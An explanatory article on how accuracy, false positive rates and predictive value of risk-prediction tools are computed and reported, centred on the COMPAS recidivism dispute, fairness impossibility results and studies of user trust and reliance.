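# Reporting accuracy and false positive rates to users of predictive systems: effects on trust, fairness judgements and reliance

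## What accuracy and the false positive rate measure

A predictive system uses facts about a person or a case to estimate whether some outcome will follow. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and courts in the United States use them to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend (recidivism). The people who build or sell a system usually describe its performance to users with a single number, its accuracy, and sometimes add error rates such as the false positive rate. Researchers have run experiments on how these figures affect people's trust in a system, how often they follow it and how fair they think it is. Many of the experiments concern recidivism, partly because a wrong prediction can lead to someone being locked up and partly because the error rates of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, became the subject of a public dispute in 2016.

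The figures have similar names and measure quite different things, so it is worth building them up from raw counts.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose a model flags some of 1,000 defendants as being at high risk of reoffending. Two years later, 400 of the 1,000 have reoffended and 600 have not. The model flagged some of the 400 (correct flags) and failed to flag the others (misses). It also flagged some of the 600 (wrong flags) and did not flag the rest (correct all-clears). A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented Model A.

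| Model A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 280 correct flags | 120 misses | 400 |
| Did not reoffend | 180 wrong flags | 420 correct all-clears | 600 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call a correct flag a "true positive" and a wrong flag a "false positive". A positive outcome is not necessarily a good one. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that a failure such as a new arrest counts as the positive because it motivates the assessment.

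Researchers rarely know who reoffended, only whom the police arrested. In the COMPAS data that Shen, Jin and colleagues showed to lay people in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020), "re-offended" means arrested for another crime within two years of release. Someone who commits another crime but escapes arrest therefore goes in the bottom row, and a flag on that person counts as a false positive.

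Each measure is one part of the table divided by another. The base rate is how common the outcome is, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Model A has 280 correct flags and 420 correct all-clears, so its accuracy is 700 of 1,000, or 70%.

The false positive rate looks only at the bottom row. Among the 600 people who did not reoffend, Model A wrongly flagged 180, so its false positive rate is 30%. The false negative rate looks only at the top row: among the 400 who did reoffend, the model missed 120, which is also 30%. The hit rate is one minus the false negative rate, here 70%. The predictive value looks down the "flagged" column. Of the 460 people Model A flagged, 280 reoffended, so its predictive value is about 61%. (Machine-learning papers often call the hit rate "recall" and the predictive value "precision".)

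### Two models with the same accuracy

Model B flags fewer of the same 1,000 defendants. It correctly flags 160 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 60 who do not. It misses 240 who reoffend and correctly clears 540 who do not.

| Measure | How to work it out | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | reoffenders ÷ all defendants | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | correct flags and correct all-clears ÷ all defendants | 70% | 70% |
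| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ people who did not reoffend | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | misses ÷ people who reoffended | 30% | 60% |
| Hit rate | correct flags ÷ people who reoffended | 70% | 40% |
| Predictive value | correct flags ÷ people flagged | about 61% | about 73% |

Models A and B are both 70% accurate and each makes 300 mistakes, so a court told only their accuracy could not tell them apart. Model A wrongly flags 180 people who would not have reoffended, whom a judge may then detain, and misses 120 reoffenders, whose new crimes harm other people. Model B wrongly flags 60 people and misses 240 reoffenders. Replacing A with B would wrongly flag 120 fewer people and miss 120 more reoffenders, with no change in accuracy.

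A and B could also be a single scoring tool with two different cut-offs. COMPAS, for example, gives a score from 1 to 10, and someone has to choose the score above which a defendant counts as high risk. If A and B were one such tool, lowering the cut-off from B's to A's would flag 240 more people, of whom 120 reoffend and 120 do not. Accuracy would stay the same because there would be as many extra correct flags as extra wrong ones, but the choice would matter a great deal to those 240 people.

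Accuracy counts every error equally, whoever suffers it, which is sensible if a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad. When they are not, Berk and colleagues divide the misses by the wrong flags to find the relative weight a model implies for each error. Model B makes four misses for every wrong flag, so anyone content with it is in effect treating a wrong flag as four times as bad as a miss. Model A makes two misses for every three wrong flags, which implies that a miss is the worse error. Choosing a cut-off commits users of a risk tool to such a preference, though few of them state one.

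Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate. A rule that flagged none of these 1,000 defendants would be correct for 600 of them, or 60% accurate, with a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. An accuracy of 70% is a modest improvement on that. If only one defendant in ten reoffended, flagging nobody would be 90% accurate.

Invented numbers can exaggerate, but real recidivism models spread out in much the same way. For a classroom exercise, Shen, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Value Cards*, trained a family of models on records of 3,000 defendants, half of them white and half African American, and printed the performance of eight of them on cards. Three of the eight lie within four points of one another on accuracy:

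| Model card | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 70.4% | 10.1% | 65.2% |
| Model 6 | 67.6% | 30.6% | 35.6% |
| Model 5 | 66.7% | 1.9% | 90.5% |

Model 5 almost never flags someone who would not reoffend, but it misses nine reoffenders in ten. Model 6 catches nearly two thirds of reoffenders but wrongly flags almost a third of everyone else. The exercise also gave students roles to argue from. The defendant was to argue for a low false positive rate, the community member for a low false negative rate, the judge for high accuracy, and the fairness advocate for small gaps between the two racial groups. These priorities are the designers' assumptions, not survey results, and real judges and defendants may well want several things at once. They are still a fair guide to who has reason to care about which number.

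### A share of whom?

The false positive rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. Readers often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, because both fractions have the number of wrong flags as their numerator. Model B flagged 60 of the 600 people who would not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 10%. It flagged 220 people in total, so 27% of its flags are wrong. For Model A, the false positive rate is 30% and the share of wrong flags is 39%.

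The two fractions are useful to different people. A defendant who will not reoffend has a 30% chance of being flagged by Model A, which is the model's false positive rate. A judge who sees a flag does not know whether the defendant will reoffend, and needs to know how often such flags are right. For Model A this is 61% of the time, its predictive value. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of formal definitions of fairness, likewise associates error rates with the people the model evaluates and predictive value with the decision-maker. Berk and colleagues make the same distinction. They call the false positive and false negative rates errors of the "procedure", and the share of wrong flags an error of "use", because people in the field act on the prediction.

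One equation ties the measures together. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of recidivism tools, gives it in this form:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × hit rate

The formula multiplies three ratios. For Model A, these are 400 reoffenders to 600 non-reoffenders, 180 wrong flags to 280 correct ones, and 280 correct flags to 400 reoffenders. The 400s and 280s cancel, leaving 180 ÷ 600, the false positive rate of 30%.

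Working out how often a flag is right therefore requires the base rate as well as the error rates. Berk and colleagues illustrate this with an invented parole example. Among 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole, and an algorithm gets 40% of the failures and 40% of the successes wrong. Among 1,500 men, 1,000 fail, and the algorithm has the same error rates. Its accuracy is 60% for both groups. But its predictions of failure are wrong 40% of the time for women and 25% for men, while its predictions of success are wrong 40% of the time for women and 57% for men. These differences arise only because a larger share of the men fail. So two groups can be treated equally on one measure and unequally on another, which became the central issue in the dispute over COMPAS.

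### Trust, reliance and judgements of fairness

Experiments on performance figures measure users' trust, fairness judgements and reliance. These are easy to confuse in everyday speech, and researchers have sometimes confused them too.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) defines trust, following John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it. A standard questionnaire has 12 items, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a three-item version. Many experiments ask only one question. For example, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people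 to rate their trust in a model from one ("I didn't trust it at all") to ten ("I fully trust it").

Reliance is how often a person follows the system. An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how researchers usually measure it. Participants read about a pair of people at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some participants were also told the model's stated accuracy, the share of an earlier, large set of cases it had predicted correctly. Halfway through, everyone saw its observed accuracy, the share it had predicted correctly of the cases they had just worked through. The two can differ because the cases a model is used on may not resemble those it was tested on.

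Yin and colleagues computed two fractions from the answers. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of cases with initial disagreement in which the person changed to the model's answer. Suppose someone judges 20 cases, initially agrees with the model on 14, and switches to its answer on two of the other six. The agreement fraction is 16 of 20, or 80%, and the switch fraction is two of six, or 33%. If this person had ignored the model, the agreement fraction would still have been 70%, so the switch fraction is the better sign of influence. However, measuring it requires the person to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, and people don't use every tool that way.

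Neither fraction shows whether people were right to follow the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the six disagreements, the model might have been right four times and the person twice. If both of the person's switches were among the four, the person accepted half of the good advice and rejected all of the bad advice. If both were among the two, the person rejected all of the good advice and accepted all of the bad. The switch fraction is 33% in either case. For this reason, about half of the 22 studies report two figures: how often people who start out wrong accept a correct prediction, and how often people who start out right reject a wrong one.

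Fairness judgements are opinions about whether a system treats people as it should. According to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, researchers measure them mainly with rating scales, and only a few look at behaviour, such as whether people keep following unfair recommendations. Researchers can also ask people to choose between models. In the *Value Cards* exercise, each team of students had to agree on one of the eight recidivism models to recommend to policymakers, and ten of the 14 teams did. Choosing a model forces people to make a trade-off, whereas in a rating they can call low false positives and low false negatives equally vital without giving up either. But people choose models for many reasons, so a preference for one model is a judgement of its fairness only if the researchers asked about fairness.

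Trust, fairness judgements and reliance can vary separately. Besides trust, reliance depends on workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task, according to Scharowski and colleagues. A caseworker may accept a score she doubts because she is tired, or overrule one she trusts because she is confident in her own judgement. In a 2003 experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite, participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had low trust in AI answers but used them heavily, apparently because asking a machine involves fewer social barriers than asking an expert.

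Self-reported trust and reliance don't always differ. In the speed-dating experiments, a questionnaire on trust and the two reliance fractions gave consistent results. But measuring one and reporting it as the other can mislead readers. Scharowski and colleagues point to two experiments on explanations that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine and found an increase, while the other used a questionnaire and found no effect. These results may not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured self-reported trust.

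Fairness judgements can differ from both trust and reliance, as Models A and B show. A judge told only that both models are 70% accurate has no reason to trust or follow one more than the other. If the judge then learns that Model A wrongly flags three times as many harmless people as Model B, they might call it unfair but keep using it if they worry more about missed reoffenders. A defendant can distrust the model and think it unfair, but he does not decide whether to follow it, so a measure of reliance cannot capture his view.

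## The dispute over COMPAS: one tool, two measures of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most common risk assessment tools in American criminal justice. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that it was developed in 1998 and had been used to assess over a million people. Its maker, Northpointe, now does business as equivant.

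Most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it has 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Few of them affect the risk scores. The risk assessment has six inputs, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, and most of the other questions record a defendant's needs. The software scores several risks, including recidivism, violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, where the dispute started, officials mainly used the scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

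### ProPublica's analysis

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published *Machine Bias*, a story about racial bias in COMPAS. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the method and counts. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 pretrial cases. They searched criminal records up to April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

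The reporters calculated error rates from 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two years of records. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date as new arrests. They treated medium and high scores as flags because Northpointe's guide advised that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores. The accuracy and base rates below are calculated from ProPublica's counts, and the other rates are ProPublica's own figures, rounded.

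| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,369 | 505 |
| Wrong flags | 805 | 349 |
| Misses | 532 | 461 |
| Correct all-clears | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

The story's main finding was that the two error rates differed by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score.

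ProPublica also ran a regression to estimate the effect of race while holding age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending fixed. In that analysis, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. (This figure matches the false positive rate only by coincidence.) The result adds less to the case for bias than it seems to, because holding later reoffending fixed means comparing people with the same outcome, as the error rates do. A tool whose scores mean the same thing for both groups can therefore still produce such a gap.

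ProPublica's data also wrongly included some reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two years of follow-up, which inflated the two-year recidivism rate to 45.1%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this and puts the rate at 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values, which depend on the base rate, but has little effect on the false positive rate, the false negative rate or accuracy. ProPublica's main comparison therefore still holds, but the predictive values of 63% and 59% are probably too high.

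### What the maker said was equal

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. In its web summary, *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and says COMPAS has two kinds of equality, which it calls predictive parity and accuracy equity.

The central defence of COMPAS was that it satisfies predictive parity, meaning that the people it flags reoffend at the same rate in each group. By ProPublica's counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, and ProPublica itself had described these rates as roughly the same. Other researchers defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. COMPAS passes this test too, at least approximately.

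Accuracy equity means that a tool ranks people equally well in each group. Ranking is measured by how often a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A tool that ranked people at random would score 50%. Northpointe argued that the curves behind this measure looked very similar for the two races. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the company had smoothed the curves and so hidden some differences, but ProPublica's own similar measure was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants.

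COMPAS was slightly more accurate for white defendants (67%) than for Black defendants (64%), and neither claim was that its accuracy was equal. Later writers have often confused accuracy with the measures used in those claims. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) wrote that the makers of COMPAS had pointed to equal accuracy, and they showed their participants 61%, taken from the COMPAS data, as the equal figure. In ProPublica's tables, 61% is the predictive value for all defendants together, and accuracy works out at 65%.

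ProPublica made a similar mistake in its public answer to Northpointe, writing that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. In fact, 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. A reader who took ProPublica's sentence literally would have believed that a higher-risk rating was much less reliable for Black defendants, which Northpointe had shown to be false.

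Northpointe preferred predictive value because people in criminal justice act on scores. It said error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system like this might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low by flagging defendants with medium scores. ProPublica recalculated, flagging only those with high scores, and found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The ratio between the two rates rose from about two to about three, although the gap in percentage points roughly halved.

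ProPublica's reply to the objection that it had ignored base rates was weaker. It cited likelihood ratios, which show how much a flag raises the odds that someone will reoffend. A flag multiplied the odds by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants, so ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, as 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A flag raised the odds more for white defendants, but from a lower starting point.

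### Why the figures could not all be equal

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University found that the gap ProPublica reported followed directly from the equality Northpointe defended. Her argument rests on an equation in which the base rate, the predictive value and the hit rate determine the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group 50% of people reoffend, and in the other 30% do.

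| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 233 | 140 |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 233 of 500, about 47% | 140 of 700, 20% |
| Accuracy | about 62% | 77% |

A predictive value of 60% means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. The group with more reoffenders gets more correct flags, so it also gets more wrong ones, and these fall on fewer non-reoffenders. A person who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in that group, even though the predictive value and the share of reoffenders flagged are the same in both groups.

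The designers could equalise other measures instead. If they kept the predictive value at 60% and cut the first group's false positive rate to 20%, they would have to flag far fewer people in that group, and the tool would miss 70% of its reoffenders. If they somehow gave the first group the second group's false positive rate of 20% and false negative rate of 30%, the first group's predictive value would rise to 78%, compared with 60% in the second. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can match the groups on any two of predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate, but not on all three.

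In ProPublica's Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was inevitable. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one, while predictive parity held approximately. Some critics wanted to flag only scores above 7, but the tool would then have missed many more reoffenders. She notes that published estimates put the cost of a miss at 2.6 to 15 times that of a wrong flag.

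Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result at about the same time, but theirs applies to the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not.

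A short calculation shows why the three conditions conflict. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Call the average score of its reoffenders y and of its non-reoffenders x. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p). If x and y are the same for both groups, the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the left side becomes zero divided by zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result holds whether software or people produce the scores.

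None of this settles which measure matters more, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. Chouldechova pointed out that unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a high score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months for a high score, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. The imbalance would be much less objectionable if a high score instead brought extra help, as it is meant to with some tools.

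The mathematics also takes the base rates as given, and in these data they are rates of arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the measured gap in base rates overstates the gap in reoffending, and a tool can satisfy predictive parity for arrests but not for crime. The trade-off holds for whatever outcome the data record, but this does not show that arrest is the right outcome to use.

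### COMPAS against untrained people

In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published a comparison of COMPAS with 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from ProPublica's data and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and participants learned after each answer whether it was right. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 answers about each defendant, the group performed about as well as COMPAS. A model that used only age and the number of earlier convictions also performed about as well.

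The participants' errors had the same racial pattern. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, recalculated individual participants' results for the version of the experiment that left out defendants' race. Accuracy was 62% for Black defendants and 63% for white ones, but false positive rates were 47% and 31%, and false negative rates were 31% and 43%. Their own replication gave similar figures. The impossibility results make this pattern unsurprising, since the participants were judging groups with the same unequal base rates.

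Dressel and Farid's finding drew several objections. equivant objected that they had tested their two-factor model on the data they built it from, and took the near-equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, argued that the experiment had given lay people an advantage because the descriptions contained only facts that predict reoffending, whereas judges must sort through much irrelevant detail and rarely learn whether their predictions were right. Even so, they noted, COMPAS was more accurate than individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?* reanalysed the same data and found that statistical models estimated the probability of reoffending better than the participants did.

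Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested the objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Under Dressel and Farid's conditions, they got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. They then asked participants to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants had. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they expected far too many arrests even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate.

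A rule that predicted no violent arrests would also have scored about 89%, so Lin and colleagues compared rankings as well. Using data from a southwestern state, they gave participants fuller descriptions of defendants and no feedback. The half of the defendants whom participants thought riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The half that a different commercial tool ranked riskiest included 74%.

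Dressel and Farid's result therefore holds when people read short descriptions, get instant feedback and predict an outcome that occurs about half the time. It does not show that people predict as well as risk tools in general. Scientific American reported in 2020 that researchers on the earlier study disputed the new findings, though both people and software made many mistakes in all the analyses.

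### The figures the public heard

Almost every number in the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe was correct. Someone who knew only that 63% of flags were right for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants would think COMPAS treated the races about equally, while someone who knew only the false positive rates, 45% and 23%, would think it biased against Black defendants. Accuracy alone, at 64% and 67%, suggests a slight disadvantage for Black defendants and hides that the two groups suffered opposite kinds of error. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar and criminologist, analysed the dispute as a contest of persuasion in which the choices of classification error and accuracy measure were both strategies.

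ProPublica and Northpointe used nearly the same figure, one to criticize COMPAS and the other to defend it. ProPublica's story called the tool "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61% of the people it flagged had reoffended. Northpointe, by ProPublica's account, said its tool was informative because 60% was better than a coin flip. A coin flip is right half the time when accuracy is measured across all defendants, but the 61% covered only those who were flagged. Neither side's comparison told readers that if officials had flagged defendants by tossing coins, about 45% of the flags would have been right, the base rate in ProPublica's data.

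People remembered the error rates. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper on regulation, still introduces the subject with ProPublica's comparison of them. It adds that more white reoffenders got lighter sentences or parole as a result. ProPublica's error rates cannot show this, because they compare scores with later arrests and leave out judges' decisions. Harrison and colleagues suggest one reason the reaction was so strong. Their participants tended to care more about equal false positive rates than about equal accuracy, and COMPAS had neither.

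## Four views on which figures users should be given

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which figures to judge COMPAS by. Anyone who gives such a tool to a judge, a doctor or a loan officer must similarly choose what to tell them. Researchers have offered roughly four answers: state the accuracy, add error rates, report the predictive value, or stop relying on summary figures. Most writers qualify their view, and some support two at once.

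### State the accuracy

Users are usually given a model's accuracy already. According to Yin and colleagues, decision-makers who cannot look inside a model otherwise have only their knowledge of the subject and the few predictions they have seen to judge it by. Yin and colleagues conclude that designers should communicate a model's expected performance clearly and responsibly. They don't argue that accuracy should be the only figure users are given, a position more common in practice than in published work.

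The case for accuracy is that users can compare a single number between models tested on the same cases and with their own record. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, treats the comparison between person and system as central, because whether people should rely on a system depends on how accurate each is.

The comparison also shows when a user does best to follow the model every time. Suppose a model is right in 70 cases out of 100, a caseworker is right in 62, and they disagree in 30. If the prediction is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The model's lead of eight must come from those 30 cases, so it is right in 19 of them and the caseworker in 11. Whoever is more accurate overall is always right in more than half of the disagreements. If the caseworker can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she does best to follow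 the model in all of them, which gets her 70 cases right. Following it in a random half of them would get her 66 on average.

Even researchers who prefer other figures grant that accuracy is easy to use. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) note in *Not all information is equal* that if a system is right 80% of the time, a user can expect 80 of its next 100 suggestions to be correct, whatever they are.

The rule works only if the stated accuracy holds for the user's own cases and the user wants as few errors as possible, regardless of kind.

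### Add error rates, by type and by group

People usually care which type of error a system makes. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of software that checks moles for melanoma. A false alarm leads to anxiety and an unnecessary examination, while a miss may leave a patient without treatment. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so using it is a value judgement, even if an unintended one. In recidivism prediction, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, point out that judges may want to avoid both detaining people who won't reoffend, which are false positives, and releasing people who will, which are false negatives.

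Models A and B, the two invented models that are both 70% accurate on the same 1,000 defendants, show how much can depend on this. Comparing them means multiplying the number of each type of error by a weight for how serious that error is, then adding the results. The table also includes two rules that need no model.

| | Wrong flags | Misses | Accuracy | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a wrong flag costs 3 and a miss 1 | Cost if a miss costs 3 and a wrong flag 1 |
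|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 | 120 | 70% | 300 | 660 | 540 |
| Model B | 60 | 240 | 70% | 300 | 420 | 780 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 400 | 60% | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Flag everybody | 600 | 0 | 40% | 600 | 1,800 | 600 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the models tie at 300. If wrong flags are worse, B is better because it makes fewer of them, and if misses are worse, A is better for the same reason. The last two rows show rules that a court would not consider if it knew only the accuracies. If a wrong flag is three times as bad as a miss, flagging nobody is better than using either model. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrong flag, flagging everybody is better than using Model B, although that rule is right only 40% of the time.

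A combined score requires someone to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another, and people may reasonably refuse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that multiplying one error by a fixed factor assumes that, say, a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which is controversial. They favour reporting the measures separately, because a combined score makes such judgements harder to see. The choice of measures also matters under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission says this means the ability to do the intended task, not the statistical measure. Providers must list the measures they used, justify them and state the accuracy for relevant groups of people, but the law does not specify which measures to choose.

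In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard one- or two-page document to accompany a model. They ask developers to list all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized, since people running a surveillance system may want few misses, while the people under surveillance may want few false alarms.

They also want results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a failed lawsuit over discrimination against Black women at General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated because it hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factory jobs.

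Breaking down a model's errors by group can reveal disparities that are less obvious from its accuracy. A card in Shen and colleagues' *Value Cards* exercise lists a recidivism model with an accuracy of 71.3% for white defendants and 65.5% for African American defendants. The model wrongly flags 11.3% of the African American defendants who do not reoffend, more than twice the 5.2% for white defendants.

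Yu and colleagues add that users should see the trade-offs of closing such gaps. They built a family of recidivism models and measured disparity as the larger of two differences between Black and white defendants, in the number of wrong flags and in the number of misses. Cutting this disparity from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a moral reason for attending to errors. Hellman argues that a score with the same meaning for two groups helps a judge decide what to believe about a person, but that fairness is mostly about how to treat people. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of wrong flags to misses in each group. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about three wrong flags for every two misses among Black defendants, and three for every four misses among white defendants. Hellman considers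 such a difference a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, though it does not in itself make the tool unfair.

### Report the predictive value

Users see a system's predictions one at a time. Northpointe based its defence of COMPAS on this point, and Du and colleagues, who were not defending a product, make the same argument. They imagine an airport security officer using an automated aid that detects 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, then out of 10,000 bags the aid flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 16% of its 590 alarms are real.

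An officer who knew that the aid's accuracy and hit rate are both 95% and its false positive rate is 5% might still think that an alarm almost certainly meant a bomb. To work out that the chance is only 16%, he would have to combine the error rates with the base rate. Du and colleagues warn that people may not know the base rate, may ignore it if they do, and may confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. A user who is given the predictive value doesn't need to do this calculation.

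Medicine has had the same debate about screening tests, where the hit rate is called sensitivity and the share of healthy people whom the test clears is called specificity. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that these two figures are for judging the test, while predictive values are for judging the person who took it. He cites a test for shoulder pain that detects 96% of the people with the condition, although only 15% of its positive results are correct. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* makes the argument from timing, because a clinician has to interpret the result before anyone knows the diagnosis.

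A philosophical argument also falls on this side, though it concerns fairness and not which figures to show users. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) denies that equal false positive rates are relevant to fairness. Any procedure for deciding under uncertainty will misjudge some people. For Long, a fair procedure weighs the interests of everyone at risk by setting a proper threshold for action, then applies that threshold to scores that mean the same for every group.

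When base rates differ, equalising the groups' false positive rates requires a different threshold for each group, which means treating people with the same risk differently. Long tests the idea by supposing that officials gave cash to high-risk defendants instead of locking them up. Equal false positive rates would then require Black defendants to reach a higher score than white defendants to get the money. Long concludes that COMPAS's false positive rates are the wrong evidence for judging whether its use is fair, but does not conclude that its use is fair. If Long is right, showing users the rates for each group encourages them to see a difference as unfair when base rates alone can produce it.

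A practical weakness of predictive value is that it changes with the base rate. Model A's flags are right about 61% of the time when 40% of defendants reoffend. In a county where only 10% did, the same model with the same error rates would flag 70 reoffenders and 270 other people out of every 1,000, so its flags would be right about 21% of the time. Its accuracy would still be 70%. A vendor who advertised the 61% figure would badly mislead that county. This is one reason Trevethan, who thinks predictive values are the right guide to individual patients, still wants researchers to publish all four figures and describe the people they tested.

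The figure also doesn't show which alarms are real. Du and colleagues write that an ideal decision-maker would check only the true alarms. The airport officer can't do this because he knows that about 16 in 100 alarms are real but not which ones.

### No summary figure is enough

Accuracy, error rates and predictive value are all averages over many cases. A model that is right 70% of the time might be right 90% of the time on the easier half of its cases and 50% of the time on the harder half. If the caseworker who is right 62% of the time is equally accurate on both halves, she should follow the model on the easier cases and use her own judgement on the harder ones. She would then be right 76% of the time, which is better than either she or the model could do alone, but she can do this only if she knows which cases are easier for the model.

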